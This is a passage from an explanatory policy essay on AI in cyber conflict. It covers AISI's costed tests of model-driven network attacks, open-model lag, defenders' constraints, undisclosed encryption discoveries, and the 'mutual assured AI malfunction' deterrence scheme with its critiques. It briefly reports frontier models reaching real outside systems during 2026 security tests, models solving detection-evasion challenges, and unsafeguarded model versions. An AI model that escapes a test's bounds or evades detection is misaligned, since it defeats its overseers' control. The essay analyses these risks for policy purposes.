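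The $168 leaves out the cost of developing the model and of getting a version without safeguards. OpenAI reserves its more permissive version for approved security users, but others could steal such a model or wait for an open-weight one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open models are much cheaper to run. If the lag of four to seven months holds, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. AISI warns, however, that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

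### Using the same models for defense

A company could spend the same $168 to have the model attack a copy of its own network. In a similar exercise over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of a test version of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Defenders have some advantages in this kind of search because they can give the model full access and it doesn't have to hide.

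Software makers are already fixing flaws in large numbers. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that big technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The Linux operating system runs most of the world's servers. Its developers count many ordinary bug fixes as vulnerabilities, so the number of serious flaws was probably much smaller.

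A thousand repairs show that defenders are searching harder, but they don't show how many flaws remain. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders would find more flaws each month even while the balance was still moving towards the attacker. A fall in the number of new flaws found per hour of searching would be better evidence of a shift to defense, but nobody has reported such a fall for major software.

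Defenders also face constraints that attackers don't. In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more for now, citing the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a target's computers by mistake. A hospital can't let an agent restart its systems whenever it finds a flaw, so people must test each repair and agree when to install it. In the model, these delays lower the share of flaws that defenders repair.

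At the time of Horne's speech, experts had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in discoveries. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

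That finding limits what the zero-day model can explain. The attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew about, so finding flaws sooner would not have stopped them. AI made these attacks faster and cheaper, which hurt organizations that had neglected basic security. Basic methods were also behind most of the incidents in summer 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests.

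### The discovery that governments would not describe

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting encryption. The agencies said the discoveries "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers.

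The agencies did not name the affected systems. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said on December 3 that the warning concerned a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's recent research, that affected other algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Many people had assumed the warning was about that research, a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind the newer encryption, which Anthropic had published two days before the warning. Whitehouse would not say which algorithms were affected, or whether exploiting the discovery required a quantum computer. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels.

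Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says the secrecy left outsiders with little information. He understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise not to reveal them. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In guidance issued at the same time, the NSA told operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies widely use, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Readers could easily take the list for clues, though it may have been routine advice.

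Foreign governments had more reason for alarm. A Russian or Chinese official who read the statement learned that American companies could weaken some encryption in current use, and that the NSA knew how. The NSA protects American codes but also breaks foreign ones, so the official could not tell whether it meant only to repair the weakness or was already exploiting it abroad. No public evidence suggests that it was. But because the statement did not name the flaw, a cautious rival would have to consider the possibility for every system it had not yet replaced.

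The partial disclosure also helped those rivals. The standards for post-quantum encryption are public, so any government or company can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with the old systems. Whitehouse said this newer encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call to switch sooner. Full publication would have helped defenders decide which systems to replace first, but also helped attackers choose their targets. A short period of secrecy therefore seems reasonable, provided the government uses it to warn the owners of the most vulnerable systems.

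Replacing encryption takes much longer than fixing an ordinary flaw. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and American agencies have until 2035 to finish. The switch also can't protect old messages. If a rival recorded an encrypted message in 2026 and learns to decrypt it in 2032, it can read the message even if the sender switched in 2030.

### Tools that expire

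A cyber tool can stop working if a defender finds the flaw it exploits or replaces the software. Using the tool also risks exposing it. Because the target may fix the flaw at any time, the owner might seem to have a strong reason to attack early.

The strength of that reason depends on the alternatives. Suppose that using a tool now, for spying or minor sabotage, is worth 1, using it in a war would be worth 10, and there is a 5 percent chance that a war starts a year from now. If the tool still works then, it will be worth 1.45 on average (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1). The owner should save it if its chance of lasting the year is above 69 percent (1 ÷ 1.45). At the rate Ablon and Bogart found, about 94 percent of zero days would last, so the owner should wait. If AI helped defenders find half of all zero days each year, the owner should use the tool now.

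Faster discovery by defenders could thus lead to more spying and sabotage in peacetime, but these are very different from starting a war. If the chance of war rose to 50 percent, the tool would be worth 5.5 on average, and the owner should save it even if its chance of lasting were only 18 percent. The dangerous case is a crisis in which a government expects war within days and fears that the enemy will disconnect or update its networks. It may then want to attack pre-emptively, using its cyber tools before they stop working.

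AI also makes a lost tool easier to replace. If a model can find a new way into a network for a few hundred dollars, its owner has less reason to use an existing one before defenders close it. The lasting asset is the model's ability to find flaws, which remains after defenders fix any one flaw. Cheap replacement reduces the pressure to use a tool early, while fast discovery by defenders increases it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

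Encryption breakthroughs create the least pressure for early use. A government that can read a rival's messages wants to keep doing so secretly for as long as possible. During the Second World War, Britain often gave its forces cover stories for intelligence from German Enigma messages, so that Germany would not suspect its codes were broken.

The durability of AI models also makes cyber deterrence less difficult, because revealing a tool usually lets the target repair the flaw it exploits. AISI's test publicly showed what GPT-6.2 Astra could do without revealing a flaw in any particular country's networks. A government could demonstrate a model in the same way to make a threat believable. The demonstration would still encourage rivals to improve their security, and for the threat to be believable, they would have to think the model could also defeat networks guarded by people.

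### Can cyberattacks decide a war?

Even a believable threat may not frighten a rival into changing its behavior. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that cyberattacks are a poor substitute for military force because most of the damage is temporary. A power company can restart its computers, but a country that has lost territory needs an army to recover it. An attacker gains something lasting only if it follows up with other forces, so cyberattacks mainly help states that are already strong. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that Gartzke even thinks easy attack in cyberspace could support defense in the physical world.

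The record up to the early 2020s fits this view. In December 2015 hackers linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but only for a few hours. An attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled thousands of modems as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting. Russia has since relied mostly on missiles and drones to damage Ukraine's power system.

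Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) disputes the common belief that attackers have a general advantage. She argues that costs depend mostly on how skillfully organizations manage complicated technology. Attackers often succeed because defenders manage their technology badly, but causing precise physical damage can be very expensive. She estimates that Stuxnet very probably cost its makers much more than it cost Iran. However, both sides probably thought the stakes were about a hundred times greater than the costs, so cost may have had little influence on their decisions.

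Gartzke and Jon Lindsay made a different objection in *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015), arguing that people mistake the ease of deception on the internet for ease of attack. An intruder in an important network must avoid drawing attention, which limits what they can do. Defenders can also deceive intruders, using tools such as false files and decoy systems.

The 2026 evidence most weakens Slayton's point about skill, since a model that costs $168 a run can now do work that used to require a team of specialists. Her explanation of why attackers succeed has held up better, because the NCSC still finds them exploiting old and familiar weaknesses. AISI's network simulated a company's office computers, with no industrial machinery, so the test provides little evidence about the cost of causing physical damage.

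Gartzke and Lindsay's argument depends on a defender who is watching and setting traps, which AISI left out. Irregular's evaluation offers some evidence on this, because its 22 narrower challenges included avoiding detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. But solving a short exercise on one of several attempts is much easier than staying hidden in a defended network for months, when a single mistake can expose the whole operation.

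AI could weaken Gartzke's claim about temporary damage by making attacks easy to repeat. Suppose a power company needs three days to recover from each attack. If the attacker then needs 30 days to get back in, the company is down about 9 percent of the time. If the attacker needs only one day, the figure is 75 percent. AISI's median of 15.4 hours makes the second case conceivable, but only if each new intrusion is as easy as the last. A company under repeated attack would bring in experts, disconnect some systems and use AI to look for the next way in.

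The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile states and criminals faster and more efficient, but considers it unlikely to change what they want. Even constant power cuts might not force a government to surrender. Ukraine has endured years of missile and drone strikes on its power stations, which are harder to repair than computers.

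Temporary damage is most useful to an attacker who needs only a few hours. Israel's hidden drones suppressed Iran's defenses just long enough for aircraft to follow, and a cyberattack on radars or communications could do the same. This is consistent with Gartzke's argument, since the aircraft do the lasting damage. A nuclear power would have the most to fear from an attack on the links that carry its launch orders. Those links are probably much better protected than the network AISI built, and no public test has shown whether AI could break them.

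## Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI programs

Temporary damage matters more in a close race. If an AI developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, an attack that delays it by six months wipes out its lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known plan for a stable AI rivalry, which relies on this effect. The plan is called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

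### How the scheme is supposed to work

The argument begins with fear of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might quickly invent weapons that nobody could resist, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals that detected such a project would threaten to sabotage it, and would do so if the work continued. If every government expects this, none gains much by trying to build it alone, and all have a reason to negotiate limits.

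Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

To keep the arrangement stable, governments would tell one another which projects they would not tolerate, gradually replace spying with inspections, and avoid protecting their AI projects so well that nobody could stop them. Delaney's advice to supporters of the scheme, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, includes building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

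### Why exposed data centers might help

Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM relies on threatening to stop a rival from acquiring a capability at all. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They call it preemption, though most such attacks would be preventive.

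This difference explains why vulnerability can be dangerous for missiles but stabilizing for AI programs. Exposed missiles give both sides a reason to fire first. A half-trained AI model cannot retaliate, so its owner gains nothing by using it early, and destroying it does not protect the attacker from the owner's missiles. The model's exposure mainly makes its owner's bid for dominance less likely to succeed. The closest nuclear parallel is undefended cities, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses as a precedent for leaving something valuable unprotected.

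This reasoning works only if the data center is not already part of a state's armed forces. If a military relies on AI models to attack enemy networks or defend its own, the same chips may train the next model and run the current one. Destroying those chips would then give the attacker an immediate military advantage, and each side would again have a reason to strike first.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects that the scheme requires both sides to remain able and willing to launch a successful first strike, whereas Cold War stability came from neither side being able to do so. Mazarr adds that a state might race to finish its AI system before rivals could strike, then use the system to block their attack.

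Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence survived even though its assumptions often did not fully match real conditions, and that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands an exact analogy, but it means the long nuclear peace is not much evidence that MAIM would work.

### Knowing when to act

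Satellites can find a large data center but can't show what the model inside can do. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the scheme depends on observing rivals' progress, which is harder to do than its creators acknowledge. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state needs those inspections to know when its threat applies. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports an international halt to superintelligence development.

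Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if it had never heard of MAIM. But preparing such attacks under MAIM makes governments more likely to act violently on a mistake. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in an earlier essay that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

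Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger for sabotage be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers could approach this point so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

Gradual automation of research is hard to police because a small increase in the share of work done by AI can greatly speed up research. Suppose AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. A foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell 90 percent from 99, even though research is ten times faster at 99.

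Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent threat can be vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it. The comparison is also weak because wrecking a power grid is plainly hostile, while training an AI model is ordinary business.

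Researchers also disagree about how much time rivals would have. MIRI thinks an intelligence recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. If a rival needs two months to detect the project, one to decide and one to act, it can stop a recursion that takes a year but not one that takes three months.

MIRI would therefore set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders could monitor compliance far more easily and would have more time to respond. But the limit would also cover many projects that threaten nobody, and MIRI accepts that it would delay some benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier limits if inspections make them enforceable.

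### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

Governments have already tried to stop rivals from acquiring a decisive technology by sabotaging or bombing their facilities.

| Target | Attack | Immediate damage | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israeli air strike, 1981 | Reactor destroyed | Iraq began a larger secret program but had no bomb by 1991 |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Israeli air strike, 2007 | Reactor destroyed | No known attempt to rebuild |
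| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months; estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to two years |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Severe damage to the enrichment program | Early estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years |

Israel's strike on Syria's reactor is the most encouraging case for the scheme. Syria depended on North Korean help and had apparently concentrated its nuclear program in one reactor. It denied that the building had been a reactor, and Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, so neither government had to respond to a public humiliation. But Syria was also much weaker than Israel.

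Osirak is a more ambiguous success. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a serious weapons program in secret. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but foreign intelligence had missed much of the program, and it took war and inspections to end it. This is perhaps the most worrying precedent for AI, because an attack on a visible project could push the next one into hiding, where the threat of sabotage would be less effective.

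Stuxnet shows that a technically brilliant attack may achieve little. MIRI notes that it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A plant that lost 11 percent of its capacity for a year would lose about six weeks of production.

The 2025 strikes did far more damage, but their effect on the program was hard to judge. A leaked early American assessment estimated a delay of a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. International inspectors lost access to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade and could not confirm where it was. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later.

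A short delay would be more useful in an AI race than in stopping a nuclear program. A state that sabotages a nuclear program usually wants to keep its enemy from ever getting a weapon, but a state that is six months behind in AI may only want to catch up. Even a Stuxnet-sized delay of six weeks would close nearly a quarter of that gap. To catch up, though, the attacker would have to keep working at full speed, and the victim could respond by sabotaging the attacker's program.

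AI projects may also recover from sabotage more easily than nuclear programs. Bombing an enrichment plant destroys its centrifuges, but an AI developer can keep copies of its model and algorithms elsewhere. MIRI points out that if someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to the last good version. If it saves a copy every day and discovers the tampering after 20 days, it loses about 20 days of training. Replacing a large data center full of chips would take much longer.

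MIRI's essay also draws on war games in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but the essay's author had never seen it halt development, even with unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes. These results are only suggestive because they depend on what the games' designers and players assume, but they fit the nuclear record. Sabotage alone has usually delayed nuclear programs, and what governments did during the delay mattered more.

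### Whether the targets will stay exposed

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to disrupt because frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to move underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and slow a project down, and a state that did so while refusing inspections would reveal its intentions.

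Wildeford and Delaney expect this vulnerability to decline as developers learn to spread training over many sites or build protected data centers. Mazarr doubts it is sufficient even now. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, because far fewer sites are large enough to train a frontier model. But each improvement in training across distant sites makes developers less dependent on those large sites.

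Better cybersecurity could make the scheme more dangerous as well as less effective. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attack. Without milder options, a worried government would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another country.

Supporters of the scheme therefore have a reason to oppose strong security. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would suit them, because weaker security would let rivals monitor AI projects and stop them without missiles. But a weakness that lets Chinese intelligence watch an American project may also let thieves copy the model. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which is hard if the most capable models are easy to steal.

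### Would the threat work, and would the fighting stop?

In their earlier essay, Mazarr and his colleagues argued that sabotage may be too mild a threat to deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 units to a state and trying to build it costs 10. If sabotage would only end the project, it needs more than a 90 percent chance of success to make the attempt not worth it. If superintelligence would be worth 1,000 units, the required chance rises to 99 percent. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* similarly argues that states will race even at a high risk of catastrophe if they think the winner takes everything.

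Adding punishment makes the threat stronger. If successful sabotage came with other attacks that did 100 units of damage to the racing state, a 45 percent chance that the sabotage would work would be enough to deter that state from seeking the smaller prize. MIRI concludes that the scheme would probably have to rely on such punishment, which brings a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the scheme can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attempt. A racing state would have to spend money on protection, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might steer it towards safer ones. These benefits are plausible, but more modest than preventing a bid for dominance.

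A threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack if it was damaging enough. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. An attack with long-range missiles would be especially dangerous, because the victim might not know whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads until they landed.

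Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that early, limited sabotage would warn a rival that it had crossed a line, and say their scheme does not depend on identifying the attacker. Anonymous sabotage can still do damage, but an escalation ladder meant to warn a rival works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage and knows who is responsible. Stuxnet was meant to look like faulty equipment, so at first Iran got no warning from it.

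Threatening to retaliate against an attacker's own AI program may not deter the attack either. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, observes that a state losing the race might gladly give up an asset of its own to destroy a more valuable one of its opponent's. If the leader has ten large data centers and the follower has three, and each destroys three of the other's, the leader still has seven and the follower has none. But if each side loses its single most advanced project, the follower may lose much less than the leader.

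In the same collection, Fearon questions the fear on which the scheme depends. He doubts that even very advanced AI could make a state confident that a first strike would disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such a complicated attack realistically, and the other side could add decoys, disconnect its weapons from outside networks or hide some of them abroad. If he is right, losing the race would harm China or the United States but would not leave either defenseless against the other, and going to war to avoid losing would make little sense. Mueller cautions that leaders act on what they believe, so they might attack to prevent a danger that does not exist.

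Delaney, who reviewed the debate, estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. If each estimate were ten points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent. Delaney treats whether such a standoff could last for years as a separate question.

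### What governments have said

Neither the United States nor China has publicly adopted or formally rejected mutual assured AI malfunction. Mazarr says neither side seems to think in these terms so far. American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

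*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, says the United States lacks a clear policy for deterring theft or sabotage of its AI, and calls this a significant gap. It recommends committing to responses such as economic sanctions. Such a policy would try to prevent rivals from sabotaging American projects, whereas MAIM requires the United States to accept that they might.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an unofficial draft treaty, takes this idea furthest. It would explicitly permit limited military action, including narrowly targeted air strikes, as a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and would require the action to stop once the threat was gone. Combining force with agreed limits and inspections answers some of the objections about vague triggers, but a treaty would not make it less dangerous to strike a nuclear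 power.

RAND researchers recommend protecting AI programs rather than leaving data centers exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack and prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add formal promises by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI programs. Protection would make an attack less tempting, but a government that still believed it was about to lose everything would have fewer options for a limited response.

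Reassurance might reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Delaney doubts that any promise a country made beforehand could bind it once it became overwhelmingly strong, which is the same commitment problem that Powell blames for preventive wars. He raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI itself, so that it would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to create a successor without that restriction. He thinks the United States may be unwilling to accept such a strict limit, and China would also need a way to check that the restriction was real.
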